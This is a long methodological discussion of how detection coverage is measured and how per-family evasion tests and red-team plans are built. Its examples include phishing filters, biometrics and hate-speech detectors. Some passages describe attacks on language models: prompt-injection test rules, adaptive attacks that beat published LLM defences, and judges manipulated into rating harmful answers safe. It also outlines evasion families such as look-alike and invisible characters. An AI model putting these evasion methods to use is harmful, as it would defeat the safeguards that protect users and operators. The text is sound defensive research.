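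This kind of inflation is easy with detection rules. Virkud and colleagues found that 15.5% of the commercial rules had more than one technique label. One Splunk rule, which looks for PowerShell started by certain Windows programs, had six labels across five tactics. The labels are reasonable, since attackers may use that behaviour at several stages, but they let one rule fill six boxes on a chart. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) observes that closely related techniques often rely on the same low-level operations, which makes some overlap unavoidable.

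### When a rule catches only one procedure

Attackers use scheduled tasks, which are programs that Windows runs at set times, to keep their malware running. Feffer (2026) notes in *Beyond the Heatmap* that an attacker can create one with PowerShell, a command-line tool or a definition file, or by editing the Registry (the Windows settings database). These methods have the same result but leave different evidence in the logs, so a rule that detects use of the command-line tool can easily miss a change to the Registry.

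Feffer, of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, calls each such route an *implementation*. An implementation is more general than a procedure because it leaves out details such as the name of the task. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, the company's implementation coverage for that technique is 2/8. This fraction is much more informative than a green box, and trivial variations don't inflate its denominator.

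The Center also scores the quality of each detection. *Robustness* is how hard it is for an attacker to change or avoid the evidence, and *precision* is how well the evidence separates malicious activity from ordinary use. The two can conflict. A rule that matches the exact fingerprint of a malicious file rarely flags anything else, but the attacker can defeat it by recompiling the program. Evidence that an attacker can't avoid producing may also appear in the logs of every honest user.

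Summiting the Pyramid, the Center's method for estimating robustness, places each piece of evidence in a grid. The rows are types of evidence and the columns are data sources, and the position shows how hard it would be for an attacker to avoid leaving that evidence. An automated calculator now works out the robustness, precision and implementation coverage of rules written in Sigma, a common format. In *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, the Center applied this approach to 144 rules for Windows security logs and concluded that ATT&CK labels alone don't show the depth or quality of detection.

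The calculator also has limits. Its catalogue comes from ATT&CK's examples and an open collection of tests, so 2/8 means two of the eight implementations already described. It takes robustness scores from a table of values for each log field, not from attempts to evade the rule. It also relies on reading a rule's logic, so it can't score a learned detector, which has no such rule. Measuring that detector's robustness requires testing it on altered items.

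Evasion attempts can reveal far more than labels do. Uetz and colleagues fully evaded more than a third of the Windows rules they examined, yet the evaded rules would all still count towards coverage.

Many rules may also matter little in daily work. When Virkud and colleagues counted only the rules that vendors had rated as high or critical risk, Splunk's coverage fell from 52% to 25%, and Elastic's from 48% to 26%. About half of the techniques each product covered therefore depended on lower-rated rules, whose alerts a busy analyst might never open. Those rules may still be useful, because the ratings are the vendors' own judgements and a weak signal can support a stronger one.

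A rule can also weaken after it gets its label. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions added to suppress false alarms accumulate and persist. Each exception narrows what the rule detects, but the mapping still shows the same coverage.

### Different labels for the same threat

Virkud and colleagues searched the rule descriptions for named threats such as malware families, software flaws and criminal groups. They found 191, of which 37 appeared in the rules of at least two products and only nine in all three. The technique labels for those nine threats generally matched poorly across the three products.

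Some of this is expected. One company may write a rule for how a malware family arrives and another for how it sends data back to its operators, and those rules should have different labels. But the researchers also found different techniques or tactics attached to rules that detected overlapping behaviour, and they considered both choices valid. Two customers who detect the same attack with different products could therefore consult their coverage charts and reach different conclusions about what happened.

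Analysts also differ in how specifically they map rules to ATT&CK. *The Exclusion Ratchet* examined 3,110 rules in one collection and found that 11.2% had a tactic but no technique. Another 34% had only a broad technique even though ATT&CK offered narrower sub-techniques. A chart drawn by sub-technique would therefore leave out many rules that a chart drawn by technique would count.

Iyer and colleagues measured agreement more directly by having two experts independently classify 115 attacks on language models. The experts chose the same type, out of 507, for 70% of the attacks and the same cell, out of 24, for 86%. When Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 attacks that Gemini had sorted, the two models agreed on the type for 63%, on the cell for 80.5%, and on the row for 94.5%.

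These experts were reviewing labels that Gemini had already proposed, so people labeling from scratch might agree less often. In most of their disagreements about types, one expert accepted Gemini's label while the other wanted a more specific one from the same branch. Broad categories make agreement easier, but they give less information about how to repair a filter.

Written rules help people classify attacks consistently. Iyer and colleagues classify an attack under harmful output if it succeeds when the model produces harmful text, and under unauthorized actions if the model has to do something, such as run code. Discussion raised the experts' agreement on cells to about 90%. A company that wants to compare coverage from year to year should write down similar rules and have two people label a sample independently, because differences between labelers may otherwise look like changes in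 security.

### What the frameworks were meant to do

A defender of ATT&CK and ATLAS could reply that the frameworks are not to blame for this, because they are meant to record what attackers do, not to measure how well a product resists it. Virkud and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They found at least 19 security vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising, and 12 of the advertisements referred to the product tests run by MITRE Engenuity, an offshoot of MITRE. MITRE Engenuity's guidelines recommend examining the low-level details of each detection, but the advertisements reported summary figures such as coverage.

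The reply is a convincing defence of the catalogues, because knowing that attackers use scheduled tasks is useful even if nobody can say what share of them a product detects. But the reply doesn't help a vendor or security manager who has claimed that coverage measures protection, since they need other evidence for that claim.

But MITRE can't leave the matter entirely to vendors, because it has published comparisons of coverage itself. Virkud and colleagues want it to give more guidance on how people use ATT&CK, and it has started to do so. Sundar's plan for 2026 listed the meaning of "coverage" of a technique as an open question, and Feffer's measures, published seven months later, are a partial answer for rules.

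Less help is available for learned detectors. MITRE maintains D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques that connects attacks to defences through the digital artifacts they both involve, such as files or network traffic. In August 2026, D3FEND's page for AML.T0015, *Evade AI Model*, had no artifacts defined "(yet)" and invited readers to contribute. Defences against evasion exist, including normalization and training on altered examples, but an analyst who correctly labelled an incident as AML.T0015 and looked it up in D3FEND would have found none of them.

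## From a taxonomy to detection tests

To measure how often a detector catches altered items, testers have to alter malicious items themselves and count how many the detector misses, because a mapping can't show this. The taxonomy helps them choose the alterations and group the results.

### Building the test

Suppose a company wants to test its phishing filter. The testers first choose attack families, using the company's own incident records, public reports and laboratory studies. They choose six: added innocent words, misspellings, synonyms, invisible characters, reworded sentences and look-alike letters. Each family should be narrow enough that one fix could stop most of the attacks in it. "Changes to the text" would be too broad, because correcting spelling doesn't remove added words.

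Testers then define each transformation and its range. "Look-alike letters" is too vague, since replacing one letter in an email and replacing half of them are very different tests. The testers might list the permitted replacements and run the test with 5%, 20% and 50% of letters replaced. Separate results for each level show where detection starts to fall. Detection doesn't always fall steadily, because a heavily altered message may look more suspicious than a lightly altered one.

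Next, the testers check that every altered item is still valid. For phishing, they can ask people who haven't seen the original what the email wants them to do. For malware, they have to run the program and compare its behaviour with the original's. They should discard invalid items before seeing the filter's results, or they may be tempted to judge the items it missed more strictly. They should also report how many they discarded, because a change that usually ruins the message is less useful to an attacker.

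The test also needs controls, which give it four groups of items:

| | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Shows what the filter misses without any evasion | Gives the evasion rate |
| Benign | Gives the ordinary false-positive rate | Shows whether the filter flags the alteration itself |

Using the same malicious originals in every family makes the families easier to compare. The test also needs the altered benign items, which are easy to forget. Without them, a filter that flags every misspelled message would catch everything in the misspelling family, and the test wouldn't show that it also blocks mail from every customer who types badly. Aghakhani and colleagues' detectors made this kind of mistake with packed programs.

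Finally, the testers fix the threshold. If the company receives 100,000 legitimate emails a day and its staff can review 100 false alarms, the false-positive rate can be at most 0.1%. The testers run the filter on legitimate mail they have set aside and choose the lowest threshold that stays within this limit. A thousand messages would be too few because they would produce only about one false alarm, and the threshold would depend largely on luck. The testers then use the same threshold for every family, as the company would in real use.

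### The average and the worst family

Suppose the testers alter 200 phishing emails in each of the six ways and get these results:

| Family | Caught, out of 200 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added innocent words | 196 | 98% |
| Misspellings | 194 | 97% |
| Synonyms | 192 | 96% |
| Invisible characters | 190 | 95% |
| Reworded sentences | 188 | 94% |
| Look-alike letters | 120 | 60% |
| All | 1,080 of 1,200 | 90% |

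A defender who expects attackers to look for weaknesses needs the 60% figure, because an attacker who discovers that look-alike letters work can use them in every email. The filter's success with misspellings then makes no difference.

The defender may also want to estimate how much altered phishing gets through now, which depends on how often attackers use each family. If 1% of altered emails use look-alike letters and the rest are evenly divided among the other families, the filter catches

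0.99 × 96% + 0.01 × 60% ≈ 95.6%.

The 90% average is not an answer to either question. It would be the right estimate only if attackers used all six families equally often, but the testers chose equal numbers from each family for convenience. Testers could also inflate the average to 91.4% by adding a seventh family that the filter always catches, even though the filter would stop no more attacks than before.

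Adding families can lower the worst-case figure but never raise it, so a vendor who tests only two families may look better than one who tests twenty. The figure means little without a list of the families tested. The lowest of many results is also likely to be low partly by chance, and testing a second batch of emails from that family would give a fairer estimate.

### What 200 cases can show

Suppose the filter catches all 200 emails in one family. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

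(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149, or about 1.5%.

The *rule of three* gives nearly the same answer. After n cases without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n, so the testers would need about 300 cases without a miss to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

This limit applies only to the family they tested, so a perfect result on misspellings doesn't show how well the filter catches look-alike letters. If the filter caught all 1,200 emails, the testers could pool them and calculate a limit of 0.25%, but that would apply only to an equal mix of the six families. The limit for each family would still be 1.5%. To have 95% confidence in all six limits at once, they would have to raise each one to about 2.4%.

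The independence of the test cases matters just as much. If the 200 emails are copies of ten originals with different names filled in, the filter may treat all copies of an original alike, in which case the evidence is closer to ten cases than to 200. Ten cases without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%.

### A separate rate for each fake face or finger

ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), is the testing part of the biometrics standard that distinguishes concealers from impostors. It requires results by family, and groups masks, fake fingerprints and similar objects into *species*. Objects of one species are made the same way but imitate different people. The standard defines the miss rate for one species at a time, as well as a worst-case figure, the miss rate for the most successful species at a given "attack potential",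 which combines the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. Because the worst case is limited to a given attack potential, a mask that takes an expert weeks to make doesn't determine the result for attackers who only have a printer.

An example in the standard compares two systems on ten species. The first catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, or 90% overall. The second catches 85% of the attacks from each species. ISO/IEC considers the first worse in a security analysis, because an attacker who discovers the tenth species can get in every time. But if something else prevents attackers from using that species, it no longer counts as the worst case, and the first system is better.

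ISO/IEC also warns that error rates for one set of species don't apply to another, and that two testers may get different rates for the same species. Testers could define tens of thousands of fingerprint species from current materials alone, so no list will be complete.

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) applied the standard's measures to 82 algorithms from 45 developers. One task was to detect people trying to avoid recognition. With the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, the best algorithm for detecting printed or replayed photos missed 0.9% of them. For another type of attack, which NIST did not disclose, the best algorithm missed 62%. These were different algorithms, so a buyer could not have obtained both results in one product.

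The lowest miss rate, 0.9%, was for pictures that usually showed the edge of the photo or tablet and the hands holding it. When NIST zoomed in until neither was visible, the lowest miss rate rose to 6%, probably because some algorithms had learned to detect edges and hands. The algorithms date from early 2023, so the rates are out of date, but a test of photo attacks that included only the wider view would still miss this weakness.

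The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, limits both the average and the worst-case rate at which a system may accept attacks. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2024) allows systems that remotely compare a person's face with an identity document to accept at most 7% of the attacks from any one species and 4% of all attacks. Laboratories test 14 species. If each contributes the same number of attacks, a system that accepts 40% from one species and none from the others accepts only 2.9% overall, but it fails the limit for a single species. A system that accepts 6% from every species meets that limit but fails the overall one.

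FIDO requires only 15 people for the attack tests, and repeated attacks on the same person's record are not fully independent. For ordinary errors, such as rejecting a legitimate user, FIDO applies its limit to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval instead of the observed rate. This makes it harder to pass a small test by luck, so FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limit.

### Functional tests for hate speech

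A *functional test* checks one ability with a set of cases that all have the same correct answer. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built 29 such tests for hate speech detectors. They drew up 59 candidates from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate, then kept those they could test with single English texts and a clear right answer. They dropped humour, for example, because people disagree about which jokes are hateful.

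Eighteen of the tests contain hateful texts, including five kinds of altered spelling. The other 11 are controls with benign texts that resemble hateful ones, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. These are much harder to classify correctly than ordinary conversation. Five people checked each text. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed that text and all others made from the same template, which left 3,728 of the original 3,901.

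In December 2020, Perspective, a commercial model from Google's Jigsaw unit, classified 76.6% of the texts correctly, but its accuracy varied widely by type of text. It caught every direct threat and 98.6% of plainly expressed hatred. On the five spelling tests, its detection rate ranged from 68.2% to 88.7%. It recognized as non-hateful only 3.8% of benign sentences that negate a hateful one, such as a statement that no member of a group deserves to die.

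SiftNinja, another commercial model, passed 96.2% of those negated sentences because it flagged so little text of any kind. It caught only 9% of the hateful texts. Röttger and colleagues did not set either model's threshold by a false-positive budget. They used a score of 50% for Perspective and counted every level of hate above "no" for SiftNinja, so these choices may explain some of the difference between the models.

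The spelling tests also lack one of the four groups of items. All five contain only hateful texts, so a detector that flagged every odd spelling would get a perfect score. Adding harmless posts with the same misspellings would reveal its false positives.

HateCheck's samples are less informative than their size suggests because the texts are built from templates. The 140 texts that express plain hatred appear to come from 20 sentences, each repeated for seven groups of people. If a detector treated all seven versions alike, a perfect score would still be consistent with a miss rate as high as about 14%, compared with 2% for 140 independent cases. The true limit is probably between the two, because detectors did not always classify the versions the same way. For example, one academic model correctly classified 34.9% of the template texts about women but around 70% of those about each of the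 other groups.

### Declaring the gaps beforehand

After a bad result, a developer can claim that the detector was never meant to handle that attack family. In *PerceptFence* (September 2026), Negi and Beshane reduced this temptation by stating in advance which families their software did not cover. The software removes passwords, personal data and hostile instructions from the text that an AI assistant reads on a shared screen. It uses fixed rules instead of a learned model, but the same test design would work for either.

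Negi and Beshane said that PerceptFence had no rule for six of the test's eleven families, including several kinds of encoding. They compared it with Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data, on the same 2,400 cases. The table shows the share of sensitive items that each tool removed.

| Families | PerceptFence | Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Covered (3) | 63.5% | 29.4% |
| Partly covered (2) | 56.9% | 26.3% |
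| Not covered (6) | 15.4% | 23.8% |
| All (11) | 39.8% | 26.0% |

PerceptFence outperforms Presidio overall but does worse on the families its rules don't cover. Negi and Beshane acknowledge this and treat the overall comparison as only indicative, because Presidio was not designed to find some of the kinds of item in the test.

Even the 15.4% rate combines very different results. In one of the six families, the testers surrounded a hostile instruction with other text but left the instruction unchanged. PerceptFence caught 91.7% of these cases because it had a rule for hostile instructions, although the family was listed as uncovered. Without this family, its rate on the uncovered group falls to 11.0%, compared with 25.2% for Presidio. A list of gaps can therefore be wrong, and results still have to be reported for each family.

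Negi and Beshane also had to correct one of the study's transformations. They meant to insert characters that change text direction between the characters of a secret. Their first version placed them around the secret and left it intact, so PerceptFence appeared to remove 100% of the cases. After the correction, the rate was 8.7%. They disclosed that they made this change after seeing results, and they don't claim to have set the whole plan in advance. Comparing a few altered items with their originals would have revealed the error before the first run.

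A second experiment shows why validity checks matter. Negi and Beshane planted 1,560 secrets and personal details in images of screens and used text-recognition software to read them. The software garbled 592 beyond recovery before any defence ran, so Negi and Beshane excluded them. The defence, PerceptFence, removed 889 of the remaining 968, or 91.8%. If the garbled items had counted as successes, PerceptFence would have scored 94.9%, and using no defence would have scored 37.9%.

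The benign controls were weaker. In the first experiment, they were too easy to give a proper measure of false alarms. In the second, PerceptFence kept only 76.3% of the useful terms on types of screen not used during development. It removed one server's address every time, although a support engineer would need that address to fix the problem on the screen. The same two people wrote the rules, the families and the scoring software, so a test by outsiders would be more convincing.

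### Leaving a family out of training

If testers split altered items randomly between training and testing, a learned detector will have trained on every family of alterations in the test. A high score may then show only that it recognizes familiar changes. A *held-out family* test, like the one Homoliak and colleagues ran on network traffic, removes this advantage. With six families, the testers train six versions of the detector, each on unaltered items and five of the families, and test each version on the family left out of its training.

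The testers must not use the held-out family in any earlier decision, including the choice of features, and must remove items that combine it with other families.

Suppose the phishing filter catches 95% of emails with look-alike letters after training on them, but only 60% when they are held out of training. The 95% is the better estimate for attacks the company already trains on, while the 60% better indicates how the filter might handle new ones. Testers need both figures, because a held-out result alone may only reflect how hard that group is. PerceptFence, for instance, did better on three new types of screen (97.4%) than on the familiar types (87.5%).

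In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used held-out families to test a classifier that identifies the work AI chips are doing. The classifier's accuracy averaged 92.2% (95.2% without white-box attacks) and was below 90% for five of the 20 families.

The result also depends on how the taxonomy divides attacks into families. If two families are nearly the same, training on one prepares the detector for the other, and the test is too easy. Testers can check for this by grouping families that the same change to the detector would stop and holding out the whole group. Even then, every held-out family is already known, so the average result can't predict how well the detector will handle a new kind of attack.

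The same method works for false alarms, as Aghakhani and colleagues showed by leaving a packer out of training.

### Combined changes

A detector can catch each attack family separately and still miss a combination of them. Suppose a spam message has three suspicious words worth 2 points each, and the detection threshold is 3.

| Change | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | flagged |
| Two innocent words added, worth −1 each | 4 | flagged |
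| One suspicious word misspelled | 4 | flagged |
| Both | 2 | passes |

A report that scores each family separately would show a perfect score for this filter on both changes. HateCheck has the same limitation. It tests slurs and profanity separately so that each failure has one likely cause, and it leaves texts that combine them to future work.

Testing every combination soon requires a large number of emails. Six families make 15 pairs, which takes 3,000 emails at 200 per pair, and both numbers double if the order of the changes matters. It makes sense to start with combinations that real attackers have used, then try pairs that affect different stages of the detector, such as misspellings and added words, because fixing one stage may leave the other vulnerable. Each combination needs its own validity check, since readers may understand an email after either change but not after both.

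Combining changes doesn't always make an attack much stronger. PerceptFence removed 65.0% of secrets disguised with look-alike characters, 52.6% of those broken up by invisible characters, and 54.6% of those altered in both ways. The kinds of secret may differ between the three groups, so this is only a rough comparison. Testing a fixed list of combinations also can't show what an adaptive attacker would find by adjusting each attempt to the detector's responses.

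### When a test goes stale

A good test score doesn't show how a detector handles unfamiliar cases if developers trained it on the test's own cases, as RAID expected them to. A team also fits a detector to the test if it tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the best score, even if none of them was trained on those cases.

To keep developers from tuning their algorithms to its test, NIST kept its images private, limited each developer to two algorithms, and didn't announce which attacks it would use. It later described only the types of attack that several developers could detect well. This secrecy makes tuning harder, but a buyer who reads that the best algorithm missed 62% of attacks of an unnamed type can't tell what to guard against.

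HateCheck, by contrast, published all its cases, so other researchers could build on it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages and adapted the altered spellings to Arabic and Mandarin script. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) then used the multilingual version to test the chatbot as a detector. A public test lets people compare detectors over several years, but developers can also train on it during that time.

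Röttger and colleagues suggest that developers could train a model on new cases similar to the ones it failed, though they warn that this may introduce other biases. Developers who do this need a different set of cases to test whether the training worked.

PerceptFence's experiment with images of screens shows a practical way to keep development and test sets apart. Negi and Beshane used 120 screens to develop new rules, froze the software, and ran it once on 480 new screens. It missed 9 of 26 lines from private keys because the text-recognition software had turned hyphens into longer dashes. They reported the misses instead of correcting the rule and rerunning the test, which would have made the 480 screens development material.

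Adding new examples of an old attack family only partly refreshes a test, because a detector trained on that family has already learned from similar changes. Testers also need to add families from recent incidents. They should keep running the old cases after each update, because a failure on an old case still reveals a real weakness.

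## From a taxonomy to a red-team plan

The testers of the phishing filter wrote their altered emails before running any of them, so the results couldn't affect what they tried next. A red team, which is a group of people or sometimes a program, plays an attacker with a goal and changes its approach as it learns. If the filter blocks one kind of alteration, the team tries another, or looks for mail that the filter never scans. An attacker who changes the attack in response to what the detector does is called *adaptive*.

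A test set estimates how often a detector misses one kind of item, while a red-team exercise shows whether an attacker with certain means can reach a goal and how much effort it takes.

### Two traditions

Red-teaming is much older in computer security than in AI. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red-teaming should be a branch of conventional red-teaming. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, but none reported a planning stage before the exercise, a scan of the system or an analysis of its vulnerabilities. None of the conventional papers mentioned an attack on an AI component. The gap is striking, although published papers are an imperfect guide to practice because companies may keep their own exercises private.

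Others think AI differs too much from ordinary software for this to work. They want separate centres for reporting AI vulnerabilities, and they worry that rules borrowed from computer security would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the AI or in the software around it. This is convincing for detectors. If a phishing filter skips mail from trusted business partners, a criminal who takes over a partner's mailbox doesn't have to fool the model, and a team that tested only the model would miss this weakness.

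### Writing the plan

The plan should start with the *asset*, which is what the company stands to lose. For a phishing filter, that might be the logins of employees who can approve payments. The team then describes the attacker's goals, resources and usual methods, using reports of real attacks and the company's own logs. Sinha and colleagues recommend making this description as specific as possible and keeping to it. They cite criticism of jailbreak researchers who never check whether the attacker could find the same material with a web search. A team testing a phishing filter would make a similar mistake if it spent two weeks on the wording of emails when criminals could get the passwords more easily by telephone.

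Next, the plan should state in plain words what the attacker knows and can access, such as "can see whether a message arrives, but not its score", instead of using an ambiguous label like gray-box. A company's own red team usually knows more than an outsider would. It can use that knowledge to save time, as long as it then checks whether an outsider could have found the same weakness.

The team then selects tactics from ATT&CK or ATLAS to plan the steps before and after the evasion, and selects attack families to decide what to change in the emails.

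A budget of time and attempts makes the result interpretable. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%,

and in 200 attempts about 98%. Real attempts are not independent. A team that repeats a failed idea 200 times may get nowhere, while one that learns from each failure may need only a few tries. Either way, "the red team did not get in" means little unless the report also gives the number of attempts.

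The team and the company have to define success before the exercise starts, or they may argue afterwards about whether a message in the junk folder counts. They also agree on *rules of engagement*, which set the scope, the limits and the legal position. In Sinha and colleagues' scheme, the company must define the scope, grant reasonable legal protection and let the team publish its findings after a grace period. The team must stay within the limits and report weaknesses responsibly.

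Here is such a plan for an imaginary company, whose filter caught only 60% of emails with look-alike letters in its last test.

| Part of the plan | Decision |
|---|---|
| Asset | The email logins of ten employees who can approve payments |
| Attacker | Criminals who want money and have no help from inside |
| Knowledge and access | They know which filter the company uses and can see whether a message arrives, but not its score |
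| Tactics | Initial Access for the email; Defense Evasion (ATLAS) or Stealth (ATT&CK) for getting it past the filter |
| Families | Look-alike letters, rewording, and pairs of changes that affect different stages of the filter |
| Budget | Two people, ten working days and 500 messages, with 150 messages reserved for ideas outside the listed families |
| Success | The message reaches the inbox, and two of three reviewers who haven't seen the original understand what it asks them to do |
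| Scope and containment | Test mailboxes only, no real employees or customers, and links to a harmless page that can't record passwords |
| Stopping rules | Stop if a message leaves the test mailboxes, if the exercise delays ordinary mail, or if the team finds signs of a real intrusion |
| Afterwards | Turn each distinct weakness into a new test, and tell the filter's supplier |

Limiting the exercise to test mailboxes protects employees, but it keeps the team from finding out whether employees would type in their passwords or report the message. A company that wants to know this needs a separate exercise with its own rules.

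If the filter retrains on the mail it processes, containment also requires the company to keep the red team's messages out of the training data. Otherwise the exercise changes the filter, and a good result next time may only show that it has learned to recognize this team's emails.

### Turning a finding into a test

Suppose the team's first success comes after 180 messages, and it then gets 11 more through with the same idea. The report should record one weakness that took 180 attempts to find. The 12 successes are 2.4% of the 500 messages sent, but this is not an evasion rate, because the team chose each message based on earlier results and could have raised the figure by sending more copies of one that worked.

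To find out how serious the weakness is, the testers apply the same change to 200 new phishing emails and add benign controls, as they would for any other family. If the filter catches 98% of the altered emails, the gap is rare, but if it catches only half, the company has an urgent problem. The team can later rerun the same cases to check whether a repair worked. An attacker who knows about the repair may still get around it, so the red team should also attack the repaired filter.

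Some weaknesses cannot be fully repaired. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording such a weakness as a class and listing each version of the attack under it. Computer security similarly keeps one catalogue of general kinds of flaw and another of individual flaws in products. In the phishing example, the supplier might update the filter to recognize 50 more look-alike letters. That would resolve one entry but not the whole class, so the company would still need other protection, such as a login that requires more than a password.

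Reporting a weakness to one supplier may not be enough. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from language models. OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that also had it.

### MITRE's emulation tools

MITRE has worked for several years on turning its catalogues into exercises. *Emulation* is red-teaming that copies the known behaviour of real attackers. MITRE's software for this is Caldera, which the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Caldera (Incubating)* describes as a platform where users can build emulation plans and evaluate their detections repeatably. Caldera joined the foundation's programme for new open-source projects in December 2025.

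In early 2023, MITRE released two plugins, Arsenal and Almanac, that added ATLAS techniques and attacker profiles to Caldera. As of June 2023, Arsenal could find model files on a computer, get access to a model on a server, and install Counterfit, a Microsoft tool for testing models against attacks. MITRE's *Autonomous Adversary Profiles* says that all of Arsenal's simulated attackers combine ATT&CK and ATLAS techniques, because AI systems rarely stand alone and real attackers are expected to use both. Sinha and colleagues recommended the same approach two years later. However, the functions for finding and accessing a model are of little use to someone who only wants to get an email past a filter.

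*Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) listed four goals for MITRE's work with industry that year, including modeling threats with ATLAS through structured playbooks. A playbook sets out the steps of an exercise so that another team can repeat it. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported that the project had helped create guidance, best practices and structures for these playbooks. It also had its first scenarios, which involved prompt injection against company chatbots, and supporting code that lets users choose which model to attack.

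At that point, the public release of the code and the new Caldera plugins were only planned. Cunningham and Dotter give no results from running the scenarios, so readers can't tell how often the attacks succeeded or whether the playbooks helped teams find anything they would otherwise have missed. The first scenarios also concern chatbots, so a team testing a malware or phishing detector would have to write its own.

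### Setting priorities by maturity

The same project added a filter to the ATLAS website that sorts techniques by maturity, and Cunningham and Dotter present it as a way to set priorities. A team with little time could start with the techniques marked Realized, which real attackers have used. In the phishing plan, the team would test emails altered by hand and leave training a substitute model for later. That seems right for criminals who can see only whether a message arrives.

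But the labels only record what has happened somewhere. Sinha and colleagues want teams to also weigh how likely a technique is to be used against their own company and how much damage it would do. If a Realized technique has a 50% chance of costing the company $20,000, the expected loss is $10,000. A Demonstrated technique with a 10% chance of costing $1 million has an expected loss of $100,000 and deserves more attention. Nobody knows these chances precisely, but even rough guesses can reverse a ranking based on maturity alone.

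### InjectLab's matrix and rules

*InjectLab* (Howard, 2025), a smaller project, goes directly from a matrix to test cases. It sorts attacks on language models into six tactics and 19 techniques, and gives each technique a simulation rule containing a prompt, a description of a safe answer and an example of an unsafe one. Howard modelled the rules on Atomic Red Team, the security company Red Canary's collection of small tests for ATT&CK techniques.

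The matrix follows ATT&CK's layout more closely than its definitions. ATT&CK defines a tactic as an attacker's aim, but one of the matrix's six tactics is prompt injection, which is a method. ATLAS lists prompt injection as a technique.

InjectLab's software only shows a menu of the rules and copies the chosen prompt to the clipboard. The user pastes it into a chatbot and judges the answer. Since the prompt stays the same whatever the chatbot does, the tool is closer to a small test set than to a red-team exercise, though a red team could use the prompts as starting points.

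Howard reports no measurements on any model and leaves formal validation to future work. He says that InjectLab rests more on "structured conjecture" and practical work than on formal research. InjectLab shows that someone can write a rule for every cell of a matrix, but not that the rules find weaknesses or that the 19 techniques are the right ones.

### The case for a list

People disagree about whether a red team should plan from a list. One argument for doing so is that teams tend to try what they already know, and a list helps them cover the rest. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes how to turn a published list of risks into tests. For each risk, the team writes some starting prompts, chooses ways to vary them and defines what counts as a failure. The tests can then run automatically whenever developers change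 the product.

A list also makes omissions visible. Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS*, the documentation for a commercial testing tool, explains that the tool derives its checks from ATLAS tactics and lists the tactics it has no checks for as gaps. This is more honest than leaving them out, but as with any coverage chart, a tactic that has checks may still be mostly untested.

A taxonomy also makes red-team exercises repeatable and easier to compare. A company that tries the same families of attack every six months can see whether its filter is improving. If the exercise is entirely open-ended, it is hard to tell whether fewer attacks succeeded because the filter improved or because the team was less skilful.

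Srivastava and colleagues doubt that results for generative AI can be repeated in this way, because the same model may respond differently to the same prompt. They go too far in calling repeatability contrary to how such models work. If a prompt succeeds in three out of ten runs, one run is uninformative, but the average over many runs can be quite stable, and they themselves recommend using repeated runs as a benchmark. Their other warning is more serious. They define the attack success rate as the share of all prompts that succeed, so a team can lower it by adding irrelevant prompts. A banking chatbot that resists a hundred questions unrelated to finance may still be easy to manipulate about loans. (This is also a different measure from the attack success rate used for text detectors.)

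### The case against

The objection is that an adaptive attacker looks for whatever the list omits. ATLAS is public, so attackers can read it too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences for language models, with success rates above 90% for most of them. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero.

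Srivastava and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from other studies. Automated attackers that kept rephrasing a request over several messages succeeded much more often than attackers that sent only one.

This is a strong argument against a list of fixed prompts or emails, but a much weaker one against a list of families. In the phishing plan, the team can adapt its emails as much as it likes within each family, so the list determines only where the team searches. The plan can still miss an attack outside every listed family, so the team reserves 150 messages for other ideas.

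### Combining the two

Srivastava and colleagues recommend relying mainly on automated tests and saving human experts for the most complex or novel attacks. This makes sense on cost, since software can run thousands of listed cases overnight. Their evidence is less systematic than the title of their review suggests. They considered 4,340 records from five databases, limited to open-access work in English, and their search terms were broad enough to include papers that merely mentioned automation. They excluded arXiv, where much of this research first appears, because its papers are not peer-reviewed, yet several of their main points about adaptive attacks and automated judges rely on arXiv papers.

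Automated red-teaming can also miss successful attacks. Usually, one model writes the attacks, the target responds, and another model judges whether the attack worked. The judge is itself a detector, so it can be fooled. Srivastava and colleagues describe a study in which modest changes of style and deliberate manipulation raised a judge's false-negative rate by as much as 24 percentage points. In the worst case, a judge called every harmful answer safe. A company that relied on such a judge would think its defences had held. They therefore recommend using several judges and having people check a sample of the verdicts.

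Sinha and colleagues offer a reason to begin with the list. Conventional red teams use tools to find the easy weaknesses before they look for difficult ones, because attackers do the same. But a team that has spent a week on listed families may keep thinking in those terms. If the team has two people, one could start the open-ended work on the first day without looking at the list.

Neither paper measures whether combining a list with an open-ended search finds more weaknesses than either would alone. Sinha and colleagues argue for a position, and Srivastava and colleagues review other people's work. A fair comparison would give equally skilled teams the same detector, time and number of attempts, and count the distinct weaknesses each team found.

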